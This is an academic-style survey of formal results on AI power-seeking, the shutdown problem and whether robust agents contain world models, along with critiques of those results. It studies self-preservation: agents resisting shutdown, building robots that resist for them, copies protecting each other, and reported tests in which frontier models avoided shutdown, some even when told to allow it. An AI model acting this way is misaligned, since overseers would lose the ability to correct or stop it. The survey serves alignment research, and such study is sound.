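Money, information and staying in operation are useful for many purposes. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 inferred that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, an idea called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the claim that capable agents tend to seek power. It defines a capable agent as one with an optimal policy, power as the ability to achieve many goals, and a tendency as something that holds for most reward functions.

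### POWER and the basic example

The setting is a finite Markov decision process with rewards attached to states. Choose a probability distribution over reward functions R, and let V*(s) be the value of the best policy from state s under R. Then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount γ approaches 1.

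Suppose an agent can go left to an end state A, or right to a fork where it can choose end state B₁, B₂ or B₃. The agent stays forever in the end state it reaches. If the end states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, A has POWER 1/2, the average of one draw, and the fork has POWER 3/4, the average of the best of three.

Now suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

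Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require random rewards. It starts from any reward function, such as one that gives 10 to A and 5, 2 and 0 to the other states. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. A gets the 10 in six of them, and going right is optimal in the other 18. The set of all such reassignments is called the orbit of the reward function.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of A and B₁. If A has the highest reward, the swap makes going right optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many members of the orbit favour right as favour left.

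The general theorem compares two sets of long-run behaviours, each described by the share of time it spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every behaviour in the smaller set into one in the larger set, and that any behaviour outside both sets that could be uniquely optimal shares no states with the behaviours in them. Then in every orbit, the larger set is optimal at least as often as the smaller. Staying forever in an off state that the agent can't leave is a single behaviour, so optimal agents tend to avoid that state when they could settle in several others.

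Optimal agents do not always tend to move towards POWER. Suppose an agent starts in the first room of a one-way corridor of four rooms, and can stay in any room forever or move on. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the first room has POWER of about 4/5 and the second about 3/4. Staying in the first room preserves more POWER, but a later room has the highest reward with probability 3/4, so the optimal agent usually leaves. Turner and colleagues prove the same point with a different example.

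### Removing the effect

Small changes to the left-or-right example change the result.

| Version of the example | How often going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| Four independent, identically distributed rewards | 3/4 |
| B₁, B₂ and B₃ always have the same reward as each other | 1/2 |
| The designers always give A the highest reward | Never |
| A is divided into nine states that the agent can choose between, all with independent rewards | 1/4 |

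In the second and third rows, the theorem still holds because most permutations of those reward distributions favour going right. But the distribution the designers used is not a typical permutation. In the last row, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going left.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns the last row into an objection by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion would give us an easy way to make AI systems safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, but this gives up the method of counting states, which the original argument about shutdown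 also depends on.

### Agents that are not optimal

No real system is optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument doesn't need optimality. Let θ be the input that sets a procedure's target, such as a reward function. The procedure is n-retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if, for each θ, there are n permutations that meet these conditions:

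- Each one turns every member of θ's orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
- The results are still allowed inputs.
- No two of the results coincide.

Each input that favours A is therefore matched with its own n inputs that favour B, so at least n times as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A. In the left-or-right example, n is 3. The same work proved a conjecture of Turner and colleagues that if one direction offers 500 times as many options, at least 500 times as many reward functions favour it.

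The theorem covers agents that accept any outcome above a threshold, agents that choose the best of k random options, and agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability. It also covers agents that minimise utility and agents that pick an end state at random. A random agent goes right three times in four because three of the four end states are on the right. The tendency therefore isn't evidence that an agent values its options.

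The result also depends on what is permuted. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five first moves. Suppose every move except "down" is fatal. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, four fifths of the permutations favour a fatal one. If rewards attach to what is on the screen much later, most permutations favour "down", because a living player can reach many more screens.

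Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be retargetable over outcomes. The older algorithm DQN never leaves the game's first room, so changing the rewards outside that room doesn't change its behaviour. An algorithm that explores well can learn to collect whichever items the reward favours. This is a plausible reason to expect the theorem to apply to more capable systems, but Turner and Tadepalli haven't proved that it applies to large-scale training.

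### Trained agents

Training rules out some reward functions as the agent's goal, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit what the agent did in training. In the game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. In the paper's setting, the trained agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or continue, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training.

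1. Shutting down pays r once. Some other new state pays q per visit, and the agent can return to it so often that its discounted number of visits, v, is above 1.
2. If shutting down is optimal, r is at least vq, so r is greater than q.
3. Swap the two rewards. Returning to the other state is now worth vr and shutting down is worth only q, so shutting down is no longer optimal.
4. The agent saw neither state in training, so the new goal should fit the training data as well as the old one did.

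If there are n states like this, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, which is at least 90% when n = 9.

Krakovna and Kramar's result depends heavily on its assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is equally likely to be any of those consistent with training, that γ is high, and that no reward is negative. If every reward were −1, the agent would shut down, because it would receive −1 once for shutting down but −1 at every step for continuing.

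Some details also need repair before a prover could use the argument. Step 2 fails when all rewards are zero, which the assumptions allow, so a prover could refute the lemma as written. Requiring positive rewards fixes this. Step 4 can fail if the agent could have entered the new region during training but didn't, because raising the rewards there might make its training behaviour suboptimal. The argument also needs a fixed scale for rewards. Without one, no uniform distribution exists over the goals that fit, because multiplying all the rewards by any positive number gives another goal that fits.

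### Which goals training produces

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making crime any more likely.

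This is right about the mathematics, because an orbit contains every permutation once, whereas training may make some of them far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward. Krakovna and Kramar narrow the set of goals but still assume a uniform choice within it. However, Thorstad's example relies on an upbringing that worked, and the dispute is about whether training reliably does the same for AI systems. As evidence that it might, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to infect people with tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence, since a model may not act as an agent the way it answers a question.

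Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats the count as a description of ignorance about an agent's goals. On this view, the argument for danger also needs the premise that, before deployment, developers will struggle to be confident that training has removed the default tendency to seek power. Tarsney doesn't claim to know whether this premise is true.

### Power without symmetry

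The theorems about orbits apply only if one set of options contains an exact copy of another. Suppose each choice at the fork succeeds with probability 0.99 and otherwise leads to a breakdown. No relabelling of states turns a guaranteed A into a gamble, so the theorems no longer apply, although for most reward functions the agent's choice hardly changes. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work.

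Tarsney avoids exact copies by comparing the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that an agent can bring about from each position. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives probability zero to indifference between all outcomes.

- If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it.
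- If all the lotteries of the poorer position lie strictly inside the richer set, so that the richer position extends them in every direction, the agent chooses the richer one with probability 1. It will even accept some risk to get there.
- If the richer set contains only a relabelled copy of the other, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but need not be more likely.

An example shows why the last result is weaker. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the "up" lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, and the second is an extra option. But the agent prefers up if it likes outcome 1 better than outcome 2, and down if the reverse is true. The extra option never changes which direction it chooses, so each direction is equally likely.

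The first two results also answer the Dreamland objection, because they don't depend on counting states. If an agent that stays on can choose to do nothing, and so produce whatever would have happened without it, then it can still reach every outcome that shutdown could lead to, however many states describe being off.

Few real choices are like this, however, since most actions close off some possibilities. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal, including power in any suitable sense, ranks all of an agent's options, so the theory makes no prediction in many situations. The theory is more informative about absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any lottery could bring about every lottery available from any other position.

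### Options and power over people

None of these definitions of power refers to other agents. As Thorstad points out, an agent can seek more options to help humanity or save whales. Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing so much that humanity permanently loses control. Only the second would be a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

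Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to get it, because trying would take time and might fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by acquiring resources first. Gallow assumes randomly chosen desires and finds just three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence thesis also needs to explain what it means to "promote"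 a goal.

Tarsney replies that money, energy and computing power can extend an agent's options in nearly every direction, which would bring them under the strongest of the three results. This supports an interest in resources, though Tarsney concedes that the argument idealises them. It doesn't establish that taking resources from people is the best way to get them, and settling that would require a model that includes people. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a 2022 toolkit called POWERplay already measures these incentives in simple simulated worlds, including some with several agents.

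### Open questions

The orbit theorems are ready as stated (grade 1) and have written proofs, so they need only a machine check. For the main generalisations, someone still has to choose a definition (grade 2).

Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under "rather mild conditions", a procedure that converges to one favouring B for most inputs will itself favour B for most inputs after some finite time. Whether this is true depends on the conditions. If the limiting procedure has no ties, the claim is true for each orbit separately, because an orbit is finite and the procedure's choice on each member eventually settles. The claim can fail if the same finite time must work for all orbits. For example, a procedure might choose A at time t whenever the two best rewards differ by less than 1/t. At every time, some orbits consist entirely of inputs that meet this condition, so the procedure chooses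 A for every input in them.

The retargetability theorem already covers partially observable environments, where the agent doesn't see the whole state, if there are finitely many possible lotteries over outcomes and the larger set contains the required copies. Turner and Tadepalli don't see how to apply it when there are infinitely many states. Researchers must also choose whether to permute rewards over hidden states, observations or whole histories, since the *Montezuma's Revenge* example shows that such choices can reverse the conclusion.

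If a reward distribution isn't symmetric, but the probability it assigns to each event is within ε of the probability assigned by some symmetric distribution without ties, it follows immediately that going right in the basic example is optimal with probability at least 3/4 − ε. This bound is useless when ε is large, as it will be if designers choose rewards carefully. A better theorem would need a realistic class of distributions, such as one that favours simple goals, but there are many ways to define simplicity.

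Quantitative bounds for learned policies become grade 1 once someone fixes the environment, the learning algorithm, its settings and the training length. Turner and Tadepalli have done this for a simple learner that tries out five actions. A bound on the goals of large neural networks is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because there is no accepted definition of the goal a network has learned. The conjecture about gathering resources at others' expense is also grade 3, because "resources" has no agreed definition. The narrower question of whether an optimal agent lowers another agent's POWER would be grade 2, because the answer depends on how the other agent responds.

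A proof of any of these generalisations would still leave open which goal training produces when several fit the data. That question is mostly empirical, and researchers would have to answer it by training many systems and testing them in new situations. It matters more to the argument about danger than any of the open theorems, because a bias in training could make the goals in the majority of an orbit either very likely or irrelevant.

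## Impossibility theorems for the shutdown problem

The theorems about power-seeking suggest that many goals give an agent reason to stay switched on. The shutdown problem is to find preferences under which a useful agent would still not interfere with its off switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) states a version in which the agent must shut down when someone presses a button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

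The shutdown problem has competing definitions. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* defines it as building an agent that follows one goal until someone presses the button and a different goal afterwards. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt count the problem as solved if the human's expected utility is not negative. An example in Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that these definitions can give different verdicts. In the example, the agent's action is worth −2 to the human, shutdown is worth −1, and the human carelessly approves everything. An agent that always asks first and always obeys still leaves the human with −2, so it fails Carey and Everitt's criterion.

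### The axioms of expected utility

For lotteries X and Y, pX + (1 − p)Y is the lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it likes X strictly more. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms:

- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: for any Z and any p above 0, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
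- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse.

Preferences satisfy all four exactly when outcomes can be assigned numerical utilities so that the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. This theorem already has a Lean proof.

Proposed solutions to the shutdown problem most often drop completeness. Without it, an agent can have a preferential gap between two options, which differs from indifference. If someone is indifferent between pistachio and mint ice cream, improving the mint with chocolate chips makes them prefer the mint, whereas someone with a preferential gap between the two may still have no preference.

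### Utility indifference

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out conditions for what they called corrigibility. Nayebi paraphrases them as five criteria:

- S1: the agent shuts down when asked.
- S2: it doesn't stop humans from pressing the button.
- S3: it doesn't try to get the button pressed.
- S4: any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
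- S5: otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Armstrong proposed a method called utility indifference. If someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a correction that makes up for the utility it expected without the press. The value of an action is then its expected normal utility given that nobody presses the button.

The agent gains nothing by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, but Soares and colleagues found other failures. The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's choices, so it acts as if the button will never be pressed. It has no reason to keep the button working, and it will start long projects that shutdown is almost certain to interrupt.

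The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent's project is worth 10 or nothing, so the project is worth 5 on average. The agent can build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin comes up badly. The project is then always worth 10 if the button is not pressed, so the agent builds the device and causes its own shutdown half the time.

### Thornley's three theorems

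Suppose an agent expects humans to press the button with probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press, and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. Let P be what follows a press and U what follows if there is no press. Thornley's First Theorem has six premises:

- Option set independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
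- Backward induction: it predicts what will follow each action and evaluates the action accordingly.
- Indifference to attempted button manipulation: it doesn't care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button.
- Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries: moving probability between things it is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
- Transitivity, as above.
- Better chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y.

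By backward induction, the agent treats its three actions as lotteries over P and U. The third and fourth premises ensure that the value of each outcome doesn't depend on which action led to it. If the agent prefers U to P, the better chances premise implies that it chooses prevention, which gives U a probability of 0.9. If it prefers P, it tries to cause a press. Only an agent with no preference between P and U can refrain from trying to prevent or cause a press.

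The Second Theorem shows that such cases are rare if preferences are complete. Its premises are option set independence, transitivity and completeness. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in each. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run, it must prefer 4 in a long run to 3 in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of one short and one long run.

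The First Theorem assumes that manipulating the button costs nothing. The Third drops that assumption. It keeps the premises of the Second and adds that only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter. It applies wherever the agent is patient, meaning that it will give up some utility now for more later. For example:

1. The agent prefers 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1.
2. It is indifferent between finding 50 facts and shutting down at once, and finding 50 facts, running for one more step without finding any, and then shutting down.
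3. By transitivity, it prefers finding nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 to finding 50 facts and shutting down.

This agent would give up 50 facts to stay on for one more step. In general, the theorem shows that an agent will make sacrifices either to prevent shutdown or to cause it, and that more patient agents will make larger ones. The theorem is about preferences, so it doesn't establish that the agent will ever be able to reliably control the button. Thornley concludes that a safe agent must violate at least one premise, but finds none that is clearly both feasible and helpful to drop.

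### A no-go result for scalar rewards

Nayebi's proposition is that no single scalar reward can meet all five criteria across a class of decision processes. These are finite, partially observable Markov decision processes with a discount γ below 1 and three special features:

- An action OFF leads to a permanent state with no reward.
- An action REWIRE permanently replaces later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward.
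- Some states that humans consider catastrophic have positive rewards.

The agent won't choose OFF while continuing has positive value. Rewiring is worth more than anything else, so the agent rewires instead of pursuing its goal. The proof also adds a large reward that the agent can reach only through a catastrophe.

The proof relies mainly on its second step, which holds only if the agent counts the rewritten reward as its own. The step also depends on when the new reward starts. If it starts one step after REWIRE, a penalty can deter the agent. With γ = ½, ordinary rewards of at most 1, a rewritten reward of 3 and a penalty of 2, rewiring is worth −2 + 3 = 1, while ordinary rewards can be worth 2. The third step violates one of the proposition's conditions, because the reward it adds is half the rewritten one. The model has no button and no human, so S1 and S2 can't be translated into it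 exactly. The proposition therefore needs a choice of definition (grade 2) before a prover could check it.

### Preferences only between equal lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. A trajectory is a possible sequence of states and actions, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and none between trajectories of different lengths. Here, the agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

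A POST-agent doesn't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because in practice every trajectory length has some probability whatever the agent does. Thornley uses further conditions to derive a property called Neutrality for such choices, under which the agent chooses X over Y if X is at least as good given each possible length and better given at least one. The table shows a case where the agent gives up one paperclip by resisting.

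| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because doing so yields one more paperclip whether the agent runs for a short or a long time, and the agent will not give up paperclips just to change the probability of each length.

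A stronger property, Neutrality+, covers choices where neither option is better at every length. The agent adds up its expected utility given each length and ignores how likely the lengths are, so it can invest. For example, if it can earn $1 now or $3 a step later, the totals over the shorter and longer lengths are 1 + 1 = 2 for taking the $1 and 0 + 3 = 3 for waiting, so it waits.

As written, two of the conditions behind these results lead to contradictions. The first says that an agent with no preference among some options won't accept a worse version of any of them to change their odds. Let A be an even chance of a short run that earns 10 and a long run that earns 0. Let B be a short run that earns 0, and let A′ be A with 9 in place of 10. The agent has no preference between A and B, because their possible lengths only partly overlap. The condition therefore ranks 0.1A + 0.9B above 0.9A′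 + 0.1B. Neutrality ranks them the other way, because the first lottery is worth about 0.5 given a short run and the second about 7.4, while both are worth 0 given a long run. The second condition, used to derive Neutrality+, allows mixing in a third lottery and fails in a similar way. Both derivations should still work if the conditions apply only to combinations of options that have no possible lengths in common, since the proofs use only that case. Without this restriction, a prover could derive any statement from the conditions.

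### Training and its cost

To train agents to satisfy POST, designers lower the reward for repeating a trajectory length and prevent the agent from remembering which lengths it chose before. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. They measured how evenly the agent chose between lengths and what share of the available coins it collected at each length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

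Thorstad objects that the second measure ignores coins lost by stopping early. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, an agent that picks each length half the time gets the maximum score with an average of 50.5 coins. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who refuses to pay tax because they would be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed.

Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because the dodger would rather pay and stay free, but a POST-agent has no preference between a long run and a short one. This shows that the agent is coherent, but it can still act against its user's interests. In Thornley's own example, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. It has a 99% chance of running for another step and earning $100 more if it works legally, and a 1% chance if it steals. A neutral agent steals because it gets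 $1 more at either length, although its user's expected income falls from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to value obeying the law. This only works if the agent's first mistakes do no lasting harm.

### Successors and paid resistance

Neutrality does not stop an agent from building another machine to resist shutdown on its behalf. In a case Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent earns 1 in each of two steps. If a coin lands heads, the agent runs for a third step and earns nothing more. If it lands tails, humans shut the agent down before the third step with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent earns 3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist after tails, reducing the probability of shutdown to 0.2.

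| | Total given a short run | Average total given a long run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Build | 2 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

The robot raises the average for long runs because more of them now follow tails. The agent builds the robot, and will give up as much as about 0.4 to do so if it weights both lengths equally. After the toss, the same agent would not give up anything to resist. This change violates the independence axiom, and Thornley shows that every neutral agent violates it. Thornley expects the problem to be rare, because the agent must be able to bind the robot in advance and building it uses resources. These expectations are reasonable in practice, but they don't follow from Neutrality.

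The agent may also use resources to resist shutdown directly if surviving would be evidence of its own power. Suppose it expects 10 paperclips after successful resistance instead of 2. The sums are then 1 + 3 = 4 for allowing shutdown and 0 + 10 = 10 for resisting, so an agent with Neutrality+ resists. Thornley argues that surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little effort into resisting. In Thornley's example, this effort raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

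Thornley notes that exact copies of a neutral agent are also neutral. However, each copy is neutral only about its own shutdown. If a copy adds 5 to their shared goal by staying on, the original gains 5 however long it runs itself, and would give up anything less than 5 to protect the copy. Two copies could therefore protect each other, even though neither would give up anything to protect itself.

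### Lexicographic priority

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops continuity instead. "Non-Archimedean" means that some differences in utility are infinitely larger than others. The agent first compares how well its options obey the human's current shutdown instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. Suppose X is obeying and earning 10, Y is obeying and earning 0, and Z is disobeying and earning 10. The agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but it ranks any mixture of X and Z below Y, however small the chance of Z.

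In this proposal, the incomplete preferences are the human's. People who must choose between answers they find incomparable may choose differently each time, so an AI that learns from their choices may conclude that they are irrational. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, the AI always defers, but if the human is boundedly rational, the AI must also model its uncertainty about what the human wants.

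An agent that gives obedience strict priority over its task will give up the whole task to raise its chance of obeying by one in a billion. The task therefore affects its choice only when two actions give exactly the same chance of obeying. Such ties are probably rare outside simple models. If the top priority requires only that the agent not disobey instructions, the agent can satisfy it by making sure nobody gives any. A formal version must also specify whether disobedience by a successor counts.

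Nayebi gives an agent five utilities, for deferring to the human, preserving the off switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. They are combined in a weighted sum, which is still a single scalar, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. In a one-round game, the agent can act, ask for approval or switch itself off. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, it always asks and never lies. The construction avoids the no-go result because the rewards measure different things and the game has no REWIRE action.

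The multi-round theorem requires that the gain from deferring now outweigh anything that could happen later. This is possible only if the discount factor γ is below ½, so that all later rounds together count for less than the current one. A reward ten steps away then counts for less than a thousandth of its undiscounted value, so the agent can hardly plan ahead. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping rewards, but that also reduces the gain from deferring now.

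The theorem covers successors by assuming that they inherit all five utilities. The utility for the off switch also penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, so repairing a broken switch counts against the agent as much as breaking one, but Soares and colleagues wanted corrigible agents to repair safety measures.

Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible successor, whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi also claims that a randomised program can efficiently decide whether the chance of misbehaviour within a limited number of steps is exactly zero. As stated, this would mean that randomised programs could efficiently solve every problem in NP, because an agent could guess a solution at random and misbehave only if the guess was right. A randomised program can, however, feasibly estimate the chance to within a fixed error.

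### Do the premises fit dangerous cases?

Thorstad notes that some authors reject option set independence (menu-independence), but instead challenges indifference to attempted button manipulation. In Thornley's model, humans press the button without first asking the agent to shut down. Thorstad adds this request and argues that it changes two things.

A shutdown request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose an agent expects continuing to be worth 10, but after an urgent request it estimates a 20% chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent prefers to shut down. An agent that respects human preferences also won't be indifferent between obeying a request and resisting it, so it violates the premise.

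The first point is compatible with Thornley's theorem, since an agent that prefers P to U should allow or even cause the button press. The point also requires the agent to value what the human is trying to protect. On the second point, Thornley had argued that nobody could be sure a trained aversion to manipulation was general or strong enough, because a powerful agent could also use threats, misleading arguments or a decoy button. Thorstad replies that this is a problem only if the agent would otherwise ignore an urgent warning about a catastrophe. As with power-seeking, the disagreement is mostly about what training produces.

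The experiments are also limited. In a study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models partway through some maths problems that they would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 still avoided it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. These results come from one harmless task, so they are weak evidence about catastrophes either way. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, so researchers can test more situations.

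Uncertainty about what humans want can also make an agent defer, but not reliably. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI and a human who know different things, and shows that giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how often the AI defers.

### Open questions

Thornley's three theorems are ready as stated (grade 1) for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Their proofs are written and need only a machine check. The derivations of Neutrality and Neutrality+ are also grade 1 if the conditions are restricted to options that share no length. The shutdown problem itself is grade 2 because its rival definitions aren't equivalent.

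The problem of whether equal-length preferences survive learning includes several questions. If we fix a grid world, a reward and a learning algorithm, then whether the trained policy converges to the maximum on both of Cullen and colleagues' measures would be a grade 1 question. Whether the agent stays neutral in new situations is a grade 2 question, because someone must choose which situations count. Finding out whether these preferences survive learning in large language models requires experiments.

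Three other questions need a choice of definition (grade 2):

- Can neutral agents avoid protecting each other and still be useful? One option is to define a trajectory's length as the list of every agent's shutdown time. A neutral agent would then not pay merely to keep another agent on, but it might also neglect useful work that requires running more agents.
- Is there a weaker condition than Neutrality that rules out paying to resist shutdown without encouraging agents to build robots that resist for them? Someone must specify which kinds of usefulness to keep.
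- When does an AI defer in an off-switch game with many rounds? *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* leaves this open, and the answer may depend on which equilibrium the players reach.

Thornley claims more broadly that, in almost all situations, neutral agents don't resist shutdown. This is not yet a mathematical statement (grade 3), because "resisting" has no accepted definition. An agent that pleases its user and one that manipulates its user may reduce the chance of a button press by the same amount, but only the second is resisting. Any claim that an agent won't manipulate its button has the same gap. This gap is more serious than the others, because under too narrow a definition we could prove that an agent doesn't resist shutdown even though it keeps itself running by persuasion.

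## Whether robust behaviour implies a world model

We could more easily tell manipulation from honest persuasion if we could look inside an agent and find what it expects and wants. The agent-structure problem is whether a system that behaves like a good agent across many environments must contain something like beliefs, goals and planning. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, traces it within agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant.

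An older distinction helps here. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) separates an agent's function, which maps what it has perceived to what it does, from the program that computes the function. Many programs compute the same function, so three claims about world models need separate evidence:

- The model is recoverable: someone who watched the agent's choices in enough situations could work out how the environment responds to actions.
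- The model is represented: some part of the agent's internal state encodes it.
- The agent plans with the model: it chooses actions by using the model to predict their consequences.

Suppose a huge table lists the best action for every goal and every history. A reader might be able to work out the environment's transition probabilities from it, even though the table doesn't contain those probabilities or make any predictions. Nearly all the theorems so far are about whether a world model can be recovered from behaviour in this way.

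### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call this map from states to actions a model.

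The map may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a heater has a setting that keeps a room at 20°C whatever the weather. A regulator that always uses this setting reduces the entropy of the room's temperature to zero, so it counts as good, but its "model" contains no information about the weather. A regulator that keeps the room at 50°C is equally good, because entropy doesn't depend on which temperature anyone wants.

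### Recovering a causal model from switch points

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more informative theorem. A causal model has arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, data on a disease and a fever may fit an arrow in either direction. But if everyone takes a drug that lowers fever, an agent that diagnoses from temperature will do badly unless it accounts for the disease causing the fever.

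The theorem has four main conditions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This covers diagnosis and prediction but not tasks where the agent acts by changing the world.
- The best policy depends on the environment's probabilities.
- We know the utility function.
- The agent knows which intervention is in force, and its regret is at most δ under each one. An intervention may apply any fixed function to a variable's value or hide some observations from the agent, and the experimenter may choose between interventions at random.

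For almost all such tasks, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences utility. The errors in its probabilities are at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly for small δ. When δ is above zero, the recovered graph may leave out weak causal links. The exceptions have parameter values in a set of measure zero, which includes cases where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, so no choice would reveal it.

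The proof works by finding the points where the agent's decision changes. In an example adapted from Levine, patients are of type 1 or type 0. Treatment A cures only type 1, and treatment B cures only type 0. The agent can't see a patient's type, and it scores 1 for each cure. We want to recover p, the natural share of type 1 patients, whose true value is 0.2.

1. With probability α, set the patient's type to 1. Otherwise, leave it alone. The probability of type 1 is now α + (1 − α)p.
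2. At α = 0, an optimal agent chooses B. Raise α until it switches to A.
3. It switches when the two treatments are equally good, which is when α + (1 − α)p = ½. With p = 0.2, this happens at α = 0.375.
4. An observer who sees the switch at 0.375 can solve the equation and gets p = (0.5 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.2.

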